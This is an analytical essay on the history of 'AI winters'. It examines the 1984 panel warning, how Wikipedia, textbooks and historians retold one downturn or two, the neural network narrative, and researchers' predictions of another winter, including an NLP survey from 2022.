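| What he imagined | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategic Computing Initiative collapses as its vehicles fail to roll | DARPA dropped the vehicle at the end of 1987 and turned to high-performance computing, although speech recognition went well | Came true |
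| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere | The project ran until the early 1990s and built working computers, but they had little commercial effect | Partly |
| The Japanese government immediately leaves computing | It began another large computing programme in 1992 | Did not |
| Every start-up fails | The market for expert system software collapsed, but some companies survived, among them the Carnegie Group, John McDermott's firm, which lasted until the late 1990s | Partly |
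| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Few companies could sustain their investment, but DEC still had 59 people on its systems in 1989 | Partly |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Grants became scarcer in the United States and Britain, but research continued there, and South Korean funding rose | Partly |
| Everybody hurriedly renames their projects | Researchers and companies widely dropped the words "artificial intelligence" and "expert system" | Came true |

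Haigh is too generous to Drew McDermott in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described". McDermott was right about the direction of nearly everything, but he overestimated how complete the collapse would be, and his one clear miss was about the Japanese government.

The renaming also started earlier than the scenario implies, while the boom was still on. During the panel's question time, an employee of a very large company said that its four-person AI group had begun to say "knowledge systems" instead of "expert systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI" altogether, to keep expectations low. Schank would have preferred the company to call the group's members smart programmers working on hard problems. He wished he could check on the group in two years, and the employee replied that it would still be there.

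Some of the decline in the use of these words may reflect caution, and some may reflect work that continued under other names. In Google's collection of digitised books, "expert systems" was about as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s. Both phrases then became much less common, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. This is strong evidence that the name lost its appeal, but weaker evidence that research declined, especially as people working on neural networks were already using other names.

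The other forecasts on the panel were partly right. Ohlander was right about the shakeout and wrong about government funding. John McDermott underestimated how quickly disappointed customers would leave, although DEC, roughly as he expected, kept its systems after learning their limits. Chandrasekaran's forecast of a dusk was too mild for the companies. For the research, it was arguably more accurate than the forecast of a winter, since some of the technology spun off into ordinary business software and researchers carried on.

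### What kept growing

AI grew as a university subject throughout these years. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes model curricula for computer science degrees, treated AI as an advanced elective in 1968 and still recommended it as an elective ten years later. In 1988 an association task force named AI and robotics as one of nine core areas of computing, and the 1991 curriculum required every student to spend nine lecture hours on them, as many as on databases.

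Committees take years to revise a curriculum, so the 1991 requirement probably owes much to the enthusiasm of the mid-1980s. But universities did teach AI, and when Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester in the early 1990s, it had four AI faculty, postdoctoral researchers, funded doctoral students and a degree specialisation in the subject. None of the group had enormous grants. A department like that could get through a winter that badly hurt a laboratory dependent on DARPA contracts.

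AI research grew in South Korea over the same years, which would be surprising if the methods had simply stopped producing anything worth funding. The decline tracked how particular sponsors and companies fared.

Some of the most ambitious projects also survived. Douglas Lenat began Cyc in the early 1980s to give computers the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked, and estimated that the first stage would take about 2,000 person-years. The industrial consortium that paid for it began to fall apart in 1994, so the project moved to a private company, which kept adding rules until Cyc had about 30 million. Lenat had hoped Cyc would learn to extend itself by reading, but it never did, so its survival is more a sign of persistence than of success. Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which DARPA had also funded, did better, and its work on self-driving vehicles became an important foundation for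 later ones.

As further evidence of the winter, Haigh notes that no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010. Judea Pearl won the 2011 award, largely for work on reasoning with probabilities that he had published in the 1980s. The field had therefore already produced prize-worthy research when its reputation with the award committees was low.

The late 1980s therefore meet the definition of a winter in funding and in the use of the name, at least in the United States and Britain. Progress slowed in expert systems but continued in other areas of AI. There is no serious doubt that funding fell, although it is hard to say how far without yearly totals for public and private spending. For the American 1970s, there is serious doubt about whether it fell at all.

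### Why the warning carried weight

Lighthill had been an outsider, so AI researchers could dismiss his criticism as ignorance of their subject. The warning at the Austin panel came from a Yale AI professor, speaking at the field's own conference in front of the people selling the products. He named the programmes and companies that might fail, and the field's own magazine printed his words before the bust. Several of the main failures he described happened within the five years he had mentioned. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can easily conclude that experienced researchers knew what was coming, and that experienced researchers who are uneasy about a later boom also know what is coming.

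The 1984 panel gets too much credit for predicting the collapse. Drew McDermott described a worst case and said he did not expect it. Of the five other speakers, only Schank clearly predicted disaster. Ohlander, Chandrasekaran and John McDermott expected AI to come through reasonably well, and Waldrop thought exaggerated hopes might be less of a problem than researchers imagined. If the bust had not come, the transcript would probably be obscure. Warnings that prove wrong rarely become famous, so the fame of this one is poor evidence that insiders' warnings are usually right.

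Drew McDermott and Schank based their warning on what they could see in 1984: inflated promises, untrained staff and sponsors who might lose patience. They did not rely on a cycle of AI winters. Their partial success is a reason to examine those things in any later boom, but it gives little support to the idea that a bust is due because there have been busts before.

*Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, a 2019 blog post, remarked that much of the 1984 transcript read exactly like something written 35 years later. It began with Waldrop's observation that the public made no distinction between AI and computers in general. The resemblance is real, but complaints about hype, confused journalists and students chasing money would fit almost any technology boom, including those that lasted. The causes of the collapse after 1984 were more specific, above all the cost of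 keeping thousands of hand-written rules up to date.

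## How histories, textbooks and teachers passed the story on

In 1988, a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed, Raj Reddy, the president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, told its members that the AI winter was mythical and might already have turned into spring. He was too early about the spring, and like many others he spoke of only one winter. In 1999 James Hendler and Devika Subramanian wrote in the association's newsletter that spring had followed the winter of the past decade, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the winter was long over. An October 2014 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* collects these remarks. The habit of counting two winters probably spread well after the events, though the remarks do not prove that anyone had forgotten the 1970s, since "the winter" may just mean the latest one.

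### From one winter to two

At first, people in Britain and the United States used "AI winter" for different events. Michie in 1990 and J. Howe in a 1994 history of AI at the University of Edinburgh used it for the years after the Lighthill report. Howe thought American academics had lost confidence too, though less badly. The 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, put the winter soon after 1988. Wikipedia's editors quoted Howe and the textbook in a footnote to show that sources date "the AI winter" differently. But in the sentence above the footnote, they list two winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993.

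Adding the two together is not exactly a mistake. If one newspaper reports a flood in Leeds and another reports one in Boston, there have been two floods. But each city has flooded only once, so someone in Boston estimating how often the river there rises should not count the flood in Leeds.

Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) covered both downturns, and later writers relied on it heavily. Hendler connected them more closely in a 2008 article, arguing that cuts to basic research in the 1970s left developers of expert systems without the new ideas they needed when the systems' weaknesses became obvious. If he was right, the later bust was partly a delayed effect of the earlier one, so the two are not independent examples of a cycle. Haigh's evidence that AI grew in the 1970s weakens this argument, although a growing field can still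 do too little basic research. Hendler saw money moving towards applications again and warned of another winter in the 2010s, but neural networks boomed that decade instead.

Historians from outside the field have also told the story as two winters. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, blames the first winter on promises that AI researchers could not keep. He argues that Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan then revived American funding but proved just as empty.

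| Telling | Winters | Years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1990 | One, in Britain | From 1973, perhaps ending around 1990 | The Lighthill report |
| Crevier, 1993 | Two downturns | The early 1970s, and from 1987 | Exaggerated promises, then pessimism that spread from researchers to the press and funders |
| Howe, 1994 | One, mainly in Britain | The decade after 1973 | The Lighthill report |
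| Russell and Norvig, 2003 | One | Soon after 1988 | Companies that could not deliver what they had promised |
| Hendler, 2008 | One, with another to come | The late 1980s | Earlier cuts to basic research |
| Wikipedia, 2014 | Two, and nine smaller episodes | 1974–80 and 1987–93 | Several, most commonly hype |
| Garvey, 2018 | Two | From the early 1970s, and from the late 1980s to 1997 | Broken promises, then empty threats |
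| Wikipedia, 2024 | Two, and nine smaller episodes | 1974–80 and 1987–2000 | No general cause |
| Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025 | Two | The 1970s, and after the boom of the 1980s | *Perceptrons*, then the difficulty of turning knowledge into rules |

Most of the nine smaller episodes on Wikipedia's list are parts of the two major winters, so the total is not eleven. One of them, the collapse of the Lisp machine market, marks the start of the second winter.

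Accounts disagree most about when the second winter ended. In 2014 Wikipedia's page listed 1993, and it still did when Haigh quoted it in a December 2023 column. By April 2024 its editors had changed the date to 2000. Garvey chose 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Haigh thinks the slump lasted two decades. A student could therefore be told that the winter lasted anywhere from six years to about twenty.

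The accounts differ just as much about the causes. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's explanation of the 1970s winter is the least convincing. They cite *Perceptrons*, but that book criticized neural networks, and most AI funding went to symbolic AI.

### Errors in copying

Accounts of the 1984 panel show how details change as writers copy from one another. The 2014 and April 2024 versions of Wikipedia's *AI winter* both attribute the warning to Schank and Minsky, although Minsky was not on the panel. They also describe both men as veterans of a 1970s "winter", which nobody in the transcript mentions.

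The 2024 version of the Wikipedia article adds that the two men described a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, funders then make severe cuts, and serious research ends. But Schank described disappointed companies complaining to senior officials, and he thought the press was irrelevant. Someone who learned the Wikipedia version might look for signs of the next winter in the newspapers, instead of asking what large companies were getting from their AI groups, as a reader of Schank would.

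Other mistakes lasted for years. Both versions state that Parliament commissioned Lighthill's report, but it was the Science Research Council. Both also date DARPA's cancellation of Carnegie Mellon's speech grant to 1974. By 2024 the editors had added a passage from a book that says the university demonstrated two systems at the end of the project in 1976, but they left the 1974 date in the next paragraph.

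More importantly, by April 2024 the page had lost its section on causes. In 2014 that section discussed hype and Hendler's argument about basic research. It also pointed out that Lighthill reported during an economic crisis, when British universities had to cut programmes and the only question was which ones. The page still listed the busts, but it gave readers less help in judging whether their causes were present in a later boom.

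Haigh complained in his 2023 column that Wikipedia was entrenching the idea of a 1970s winter. Within a few months its editors had added his argument under the heading "Contrary view", but the introduction still listed two major winters and did not mention that anyone disagreed.

Haigh's correction has also been copied carelessly. In his columns he rejects the winter of the 1970s but calls the later one real. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of a podcast interview with him, lists among its key points that the AI winter is mostly a myth.

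### Who told the story

Haigh traces the memory of a 1970s winter to people from the few laboratories that ARPA's cuts hit hardest. According to TWiT's summary, he now adds that MIT insiders did not describe the late 1970s as a time of worldwide retrenchment until the 1990s.

Many of the storytellers' careers fit this explanation. Crevier took his doctorate at MIT in 1974. Nils Nilsson, who wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), worked at the Stanford Research Institute and later became a Stanford professor. Michie and Howe were both at Edinburgh, which lost more than any other British laboratory. Michael Wooldridge, a British AI researcher who wrote a recent popular history, is an exception. He belongs to a later generation and must have learned about the early 1970s from other people. Haigh observes in *Communications of the ACM* that Nilsson and Wooldridge both organise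 their histories around changes in government funding.

Several accounts of the AI winters repeat a single recollection by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He told Crevier that researchers had promised ARPA too much, had fallen short, and had then felt obliged to promise even more in their next proposals. He also recalled that people at the agency had decided that some researchers would "be taught a lesson" by having their $2-million-a-year contracts cut almost to zero. The quotation appears in Crevier's book, both versions of the Wikipedia article and Garvey's essay, and a reader could easily mistake this repetition for independent confirmation. Moravec was a doctoral student at Stanford for most of the 1970s, so he was probably repeating what he had heard from others. Even if he was right, few researchers had contracts that large, so his story is evidence about the leading laboratories and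 not about the whole field.

Insiders may be right, since they saw the events firsthand. Moravec blamed his own colleagues, which makes him more believable than someone who blamed only the funders. But hardly anyone asked the people at the many smaller departments who also lived through these events.

Garvey complains more broadly that AI insiders and developers have written most of the field's history, usually from a narrowly American point of view. His examples include Crevier, Nilsson and Pamela McCorduck, a writer who also co-wrote a book with Feigenbaum. Yet he had to use insiders as sources too. His account of the early 1970s relies on Moravec's quotation and on Feigenbaum's description of the cuts as the "end of Eden", which comes from an interview Nilsson conducted. To get away from American accounts, Garvey borrowed the Japanese AI developer Yutaka Matsuo's division of AI's history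 into three booms. He based his conclusion that booms in AI "have always been followed by busts" on two booms.

Garvey is more original on what Americans forgot. He writes that after Japan's Fifth Generation project disappointed, many people in American computing claimed never to have taken it seriously, and nobody judged the Western programmes that had copied it by the same standard. The second claim is a little too strong, because his own reading list includes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's book on DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. But they were historians, and students are more likely to hear about Japan's failure than about Britain's Alvey programme or Europe's ESPRIT.

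Historians have since tried to collect more testimony. The Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), a transcript of a meeting of expert systems pioneers, lists company founders such as Peter Hart and Douglas Lenat alongside half a dozen historians, including Haigh and Garvey. Such meetings preserve details that would otherwise be lost, but they again rely on the people who ran the 1980s boom to explain how it ended.

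### Textbooks and teachers

For a long time a few institutions also controlled what students read. Eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977. Haigh reported in *Communications of the ACM* that all eight had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and that three had written their doctorates under Minsky. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the most widely used of these books. Fifteen years later, Haigh's teachers in Manchester assigned him an updated edition.

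Winston never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, where they are now the main method. Elaine Rich gave them two sentences in her rival textbook of 1983. She wrote that none of the attempts to build learning programs from a random network had met "with any degree of success", and that she would therefore not discuss them further. Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, in *Nature*.

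The philosopher Thomas Kuhn would have expected these omissions. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists rewrite their textbooks after every major change of theory, presenting the past as steady progress toward current ideas and leaving out whatever does not fit. Students of physics or chemistry therefore learn a tidied history too.

A 1994 interview in Manchester shows how thoroughly earlier work could be forgotten. David Brée, the professor who led the university's AI group, told Haigh that AI had perhaps three "islands of success" and that neural networks were the most recent. When Haigh reread the interview for *Communications of the ACM*, he was startled by this, because researchers had been building neural networks since the field began. Computer scientists in the late 1970s had considered them old and discredited, but by the mid-1990s they seemed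 new and exciting.

But Kuhn's account does not explain why AI researchers remember their busts so well. He would expect textbooks to make progress look smooth, but AI students hear early on about failed promises and lost grants. When Wooldridge told a colleague that he planned to tell the story of AI through its failed ideas, she replied that it would be a very long book. Physicists also lose funding. Congress cancelled a giant particle accelerator in Texas in 1993, after spending about $2 billion on it, but an introduction to physics would hardly use that date to divide the subject's history into periods.

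One possible reason is that the people telling the story have given up the methods that failed. A lecturer who teaches neural networks can describe the collapse of expert systems without embarrassment, and the comparison makes the current method look better. That would bring AI closer to Kuhn's pattern after all. Another reason may be that AI researchers had to watch budgets closely because the field depended for so long on a few sponsors. Both are guesses, and nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers about where they first heard of the winters or what their teachers concluded from them.

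Old documents also reach new readers through selective quotation. The 2019 blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* reproduces 21 remarks from the 1984 transcript. Seven are from Schank, the gloomiest speaker, and none are from Ohlander, who expected government funding to continue, or Drew McDermott, who said he thought the worst case unlikely. Someone who knows the panel only from the blog post would probably think it more pessimistic than it was. *AI Magazine*'s recommended citation for McDermott and colleagues also omits Ohlander, listing only five of the six speakers.

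### Booms that the story leaves out

Researchers in the years after 1987 had enthusiasms of their own, and some of them ended in disappointment. Few students hear about these.

Software agents are programs that act for a user, for example by searching the web for a good price. In a 1996 article, Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based organisation that did not invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, Nwana and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, who tell this story, also counted Google Scholar results for "software agents" and found 463 for 1990–94, 6,320 for 1995–99 and 15,700 for 2000–04. They warn that such counts include duplicates and change over time. Researchers were also publishing more overall in those years, but that can hardly explain a 34-fold increase in a decade.

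The count stayed above 15,000 in every five-year period until 2019, so research continued while the commercial hopes failed. That probably helped keep the episode out of histories organised around funding cuts.

The Semantic Web drew on the same idea. In 2001 Hendler, Tim Berners-Lee and Ora Lassila published its founding article, which described agents that would read web pages and arrange appointments for their owners. Hendler also managed DARPA's programme on the Semantic Web and was disappointed with the result. Hendler, one of the best-known people to warn of a new AI winter, had therefore helped to lead a boom that the usual story leaves out.

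Haigh adds artificial life, the attempt to study living things by simulating them. The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time. In 1996 the philosopher Andy Clark still counted artificial life, which he defined broadly, as one of the three main approaches to AI, alongside symbolic AI and neural networks. Artificial life then faded as a separate field.

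These booms probably dropped out of the story mainly because they weren't called AI. Lassila said in a 2024 lecture that Semantic Web researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because of its bad reputation, much as neural network researchers had. A historian who looks only for work labelled AI will therefore count too few booms.

### The lesson from neural networks

Neural network researchers passed on a different story, in which Minsky and Papert's book persuaded the field to abandon a good idea, and a few stubborn people kept working on it and were eventually proved right. The dates also differ from those in the general story. A January 2021 version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives neural networks a separate "winter" that ended in the mid-1980s, just before the general one began.

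This story is right that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks while most computer scientists ignored them, and that the methods they developed are the basis of modern AI. Hinton has often recalled that his doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, urged him to switch to symbolic AI. Students now hear that anecdote as a warning against taking such advice.

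The beginning of the story is more doubtful. In the 1990s, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied the perceptrons controversy and called the familiar version an "official history". He argued that researchers at the time could read Minsky and Papert's proofs in several ways. The view that neural networks were a dead end won in large part because symbolic AI was growing more powerful, and its leaders controlled money and jobs. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history again. Other historians have found that much work on pattern recognition continued in engineering schools, outside AI departments, so it is also too strong to say that the work was abandoned.

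It is also unclear whether the field gave up too early. Minsky and Papert were right about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train deeper ones. Back-propagation became widely known only in 1986, and it needed far more data and computing power than most laboratories had. A student who started on neural networks at 25, in the year *Perceptrons* came out, would have been 68 when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so it might have been sensible to work on something else for the first twenty years.

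The larger problem is selection bias. Suppose twenty groups each stick with an unfashionable method for thirty years, and one succeeds. Its leader gives the keynotes, and the audience learns that persistence works, although it worked for only one group in twenty. Lenat worked on Cyc and its hand-written rules for about four decades, but according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, it is still nowhere near general intelligence. Nobody tells students to be more like Lenat, although he was as stubborn as Hinton and his reasons seemed good to many people at the time.

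Researchers who disagree about the present can all find support in the neural network story. Someone who works on neural networks today can point out that critics have wrongly declared them a dead end before. Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp draw the opposite conclusion in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), which describes AI as a web of research threads that grow, combine and sometimes fade. According to a summary by their university, VUB (2026), they argue that the field needs rival traditions to stay resilient and is at risk of losing them. Steels and van Trijp have an interest in this argument because they have long worked on approaches to language outside the mainstream. But neural networks were once a rival tradition too, and AI would be much worse off if everyone had dropped them.

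People have drawn different conclusions from the story of the winters. Hendler used it to argue for basic research, and Garvey to argue for distrusting promises. A cautious supervisor might tell a student that booms end, so it is safer to learn skills that employers outside AI will want. A bolder one might answer that AI recovered every time, so the best moment to join is when everyone else is leaving. Both would be citing the same events, so the student would need some other reason to prefer one view.

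## Researchers expect another winter, 2012 to 2022

When AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, people in AI already had a story about how booms end. Over the next ten years, some used it to predict another winter. Others cited the past winters to caution against exaggerated claims, without saying much about future funding. A few looked for a remedy, assuming that researchers who understood the earlier winters could prevent the next one. These uses are not entirely consistent. If researchers can prevent a winter, winters do not come on a fixed schedule, and a prediction of one may turn out false because it frightens people into promising less.

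### A cycle of thirty years

In *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, Chauvet (2018) made the boldest claim about timing, that the same controversy had returned every thirty years since 1958, "almost to the clock". In each round, researchers build impressive programs and make large claims for them, philosophers object, and the work runs into unexpected difficulties.

The first round began with Rosenblatt's perceptron and the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that AI had a "recurrent pattern" of early success followed by sudden difficulty. In the second round, in 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart criticised symbolic AI for its trouble with everyday knowledge, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the newly revived neural networks. Chauvet saw a third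 round starting in 2018, with some of the same people. Hector Levesque had written in 1988 about how easily people can answer a question they have never considered, such as whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Thirty years later he was asking why AI had still made so little progress on the subject.

The regularity depends on a wrong date. Chauvet dates Dreyfus's paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* to 1958, but Dreyfus published it in 1965, which makes the first gap 23 years instead of 30. There are also only two gaps, and Chauvet could have chosen other years, such as 1972, when Dreyfus published a book against AI.

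Even with better dates, Chauvet's cycle would be one of criticism, not funding. The second round of criticism came a year after the Lisp machine market collapsed, too late to warn investors. Chauvet is more convincing on a smaller point, that critics kept raising the same objections because nobody had solved the problem of common sense. But funding both rose and fell while that problem remained unsolved.

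### Four reasons for overconfidence

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, gave a better argument for the same kind of prediction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote in mid-2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue". She did not rely on dates. She thought researchers kept making promises they could not keep because they misunderstood intelligence, and she described four mistaken assumptions behind the promises:

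1. **Progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence.** Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
2. **Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard ones are hard.** Computers mastered chess and Go, but walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone turned out to be much harder for them.
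3. **A program has the abilities its name suggests.** In 1976 Drew McDermott complained about programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell saw the same mistake in the names of tests. A program could beat people at a "reading comprehension" test by exploiting statistical shortcuts, and newspapers would report that computers read better than humans.
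4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** If so, a computer could have it without a body. Mitchell thought nearly all AI research had taken this for granted.

Each assumption would make forecasts too optimistic, and Mitchell could cite many failed forecasts. Several car companies had promised self-driving cars for 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk had promised more than a million within a year.

Failed forecasts do not necessarily lead to a winter. Sponsors leave when they do not get what they were paying for, and many were not paying for human-level intelligence. A company that uses speech recognition in its call centre has no reason to cancel the contract because the program falls short of that. Mitchell herself wrote that AI kept advancing in narrow areas, and those advances might have been enough to sustain funding. Investment in self-driving cars, which she listed among the technologies that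 had proved harder than expected, was high in the year she wrote. Her list also included conversational companions, and ChatGPT came out the following year.

Mitchell also made the past look more cyclical than it was. She quoted McDermott's worst case from the 1984 panel and wrote that he was describing "a cyclical pattern in the field". McDermott had described a single collapse, and her quotation omits that he thought it unlikely. A reader would conclude that an expert had already recognised the cycle in 1984.

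### Caution and remedy

Henry Kautz of the University of Rochester used the history of AI summers and winters mainly as a caution. In *The Third AI Summer* (Kautz 2020), a lecture to the AAAI conference in February 2020, he attributed the first summer to optimism about general problem solving, the second to knowledge engineering and the third to machine learning. He considered the stakes "incalculably higher" this time. He gave a version of the talk at a summer school in Taipei in 2021 and called one of its three parts "AI for Bad", so he was evidently worried about what AI might do as well as about its funding.

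In the Taipei slides, Kautz told students that enthusiasm, funding and approaches in AI "have been cyclical". He illustrated this with the Gartner hype cycle, a curve that consultants use to show how expectations of a new technology develop. Despite its name, the curve shows a single rise and fall, followed by a partial recovery that levels off. It might describe one boom well, but it gives no reason to expect another bust after the recovery. At the time, Kautz directed the National Science Foundation division responsible for AI research, which gave him influence over American funding.

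Kautz dated the first winter from 1967 to 1977, whereas Mitchell thought the spring had lasted into the early 1970s. They therefore disagreed about whether 1970 was winter or spring, which makes it hard to use the seasons to predict anything.

The clearest attempt at a remedy came from medicine. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022), in *A Brief History of AI*, most of whom worked in medical imaging, wrote that AI had "essentially fallen apart twice". They reviewed its history partly to find out how to prevent a third collapse. They gave three reasons for the first:

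- Researchers copied how people solve problems instead of analysing the problems themselves.
- They tested programs on toy problems and assumed that faster computers would handle real ones.
- Minsky's criticism of the simplest neural networks gave all neural networks a bad name.

The second reason is sound and still useful. A hospital should want to know whether a program that reads scans well in one laboratory also works on another hospital's patients, before anyone promises that it will.

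The rest of the diagnosis is less reliable. Toosi and colleagues wrote that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were aimed mostly at neural networks, but ALPAC's report was about machine translation, and Lighthill mainly criticised robots and the symbolic AI behind them. This matters because the remedy depends on the cause. People who think critics of neural networks caused the first winter will conclude that the field should protect unfashionable methods, while those who have read ALPAC's figures will want to check whether a program costs more than the people it replaces.

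Researchers can also do only so much to prevent winters by behaving better. If they had promised less in the 1960s, Congress would still have restricted military research during the Vietnam War. More modest claims would not have saved the Lisp machine companies from cheaper workstations either.

### The case that the cycle was over

Geoffrey Hinton made an exaggerated forecast about medical imaging in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. He told *Wired* in December 2018 that there would not be another winter, because AI now drove people's phones, whereas in the earlier winters it had not been part of everyday life. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had admitted to *MIT Technology Review* in December 2016 that there was hype, but he also thought AI was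 producing too much real value to crash as it had before.

Their reasoning addresses Haigh's point that the early field depended on a few sponsors. If a billion people search the photographs on their phones by typing "dog", the company that sells the phones will want to keep that feature working even if every government agency loses interest in the field.

Companies used expert systems in the 1980s too, and a bust still followed. But an expert system usually served one company, which had to pay specialists to keep its rules up to date. A neural network on a phone serves millions of people at little extra cost per user, so Hinton and Ng had good reason to think this boom was different. Their argument is stronger for products than for research, since a company can keep a speech recogniser and dismiss half the people who were trying to improve it. Both men also worked for companies that were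 investing heavily in AI, so they had as much interest in denying that a winter was coming as critics had in predicting one.

### What ordinary researchers expected

Prominent people wrote these warnings and denials, and their colleagues may have thought differently. The best measurement of wider opinion comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran from May to June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. It is called a metasurvey because it asked respondents to guess their colleagues' opinions as well as give their own.

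Two of the 32 statements predicted an "NLP winter", one within 10 years and the other within 30. Michael and colleagues defined such a winter as a fall of at least 50 per cent from the peak in both funding and job opportunities in NLP research and development. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, or they could decline to take a side, for instance by saying they knew too little.

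| An NLP winter will come within | Agreed or weakly agreed | Average guess about colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% | 38% |
| 30 years | 62% | 51% |

The percentages in the middle column leave out people who did not take a side.

Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. The sample was not random. Some 58 per cent lived in the United States and 3 per cent in China, compared with 35 per cent and 9 per cent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. About three-quarters of the respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP, and 37 per cent had heard about the survey there. Nearly three-quarters worked or studied at universities. It is hard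 to say which way these biases pushed the answers, because Americans on Twitter had probably seen both more arguments about hype and more of the excitement than most researchers.

The 10-year figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 7 per cent, about 20 people, agreed without reservation. The others who agreed chose "weakly agree", and the instructions told people to pick a weak answer even if they had only a slight preference. Many other respondents answered that they did not know enough about winters to take a side.

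The share of people who expect an event is also different from the probability they give it. If everyone in a room thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, nobody will raise a hand when asked who expects rain. Similarly, although 30 per cent of the group expected a winter by 2032, the average probability the whole group gave it could have been well above or below 30 per cent.

Respondents overestimated how worried their colleagues were about the next ten years and underestimated how worried they were about the next thirty. This may partly reflect uncertainty. Both guesses are closer to 50 per cent than the true figures are, and people who are unsure often guess near the middle, as Michael and colleagues point out about the survey in general.

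In the 2023 version, Michael and colleagues also discuss a rule from research on the wisdom of crowds. When only a well-informed minority knows a fact, an answer that is more popular than people expected is more often right than the majority's answer. Applied to winters, the rule would favour no winter by 2032 but one by 2052. Michael and colleagues did not treat such answers as true, since the rule has a more mixed record with predictions.

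### What they may have meant by a winter

The survey's definition is clear but demanding. Nobody has shown that AI funding fell by half in either of the earlier winters, let alone that jobs did too. Most respondents therefore expected that, within 30 years, something would happen that may never have happened before to AI as a whole. However, the definition does not say how long the fall must last, so a crash followed by a full recovery two years later would count.

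Michael and colleagues did not ask people why they expected a winter, but they suggested three possible reasons:

- **Innovation might stall.** This comes closest to the usual story of the earlier winters.
- **A few rich companies might monopolise the ability to advance the field.** Most respondents expected industry to produce the most cited papers of the next decade. A professor who could no longer compete might well call this a winter, even if total spending on NLP was rising.
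- **NLP might stop being a separate field.** Some respondents suggested this themselves. If the same people did the same work under the name of AI, jobs in "NLP" would disappear without anyone losing one.

Only a stall would support the prediction that the whole AI boom will end in a bust. In the other two cases, NLP could have a winter while AI as a whole did better than ever.

Many respondents had reasons to expect a stall. Only 17 per cent thought that existing methods, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and 67 per cent thought most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value. If these doubts were the main reason people expected a winter, those with the strongest doubts about scale should have been much more likely to expect one. Michael and colleagues list the 20 strongest correlations between answers from different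 parts of the survey, and none involves expecting a winter. The weakest on the list is 0.28, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so expecting a winter was at most loosely connected with opinions about scale. The expectation may have had another source, such as the story of the earlier winters.

### Lived and inherited experience

Few of the respondents could have been remembering an AI winter from their own careers. Michael and colleagues also asked when people had first published research in NLP. Only 20 per cent gave a year before 2009, and the earliest was 1985. About 70 per cent had started in 2009 or later, and half had started in 2015 or later, when the deep learning boom was well under way.

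Nobody in the sample had therefore published in NLP during the 1970s. How many lived through the second winter depends on when it ended. If it ended in 1993, the number must be small, since they had to start by then to see any of it. If it lasted two decades, as Haigh thinks, most of the older fifth began their careers during it. But only those who published in the first two or three years after 1985 could have watched the boom collapse as NLP researchers, because the rest started after it.

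The older fifth is about 65 people. Even if all of them expected a winter within 30 years, they would be well under half of those who did, so most of the people who expected a winter had never worked through one.

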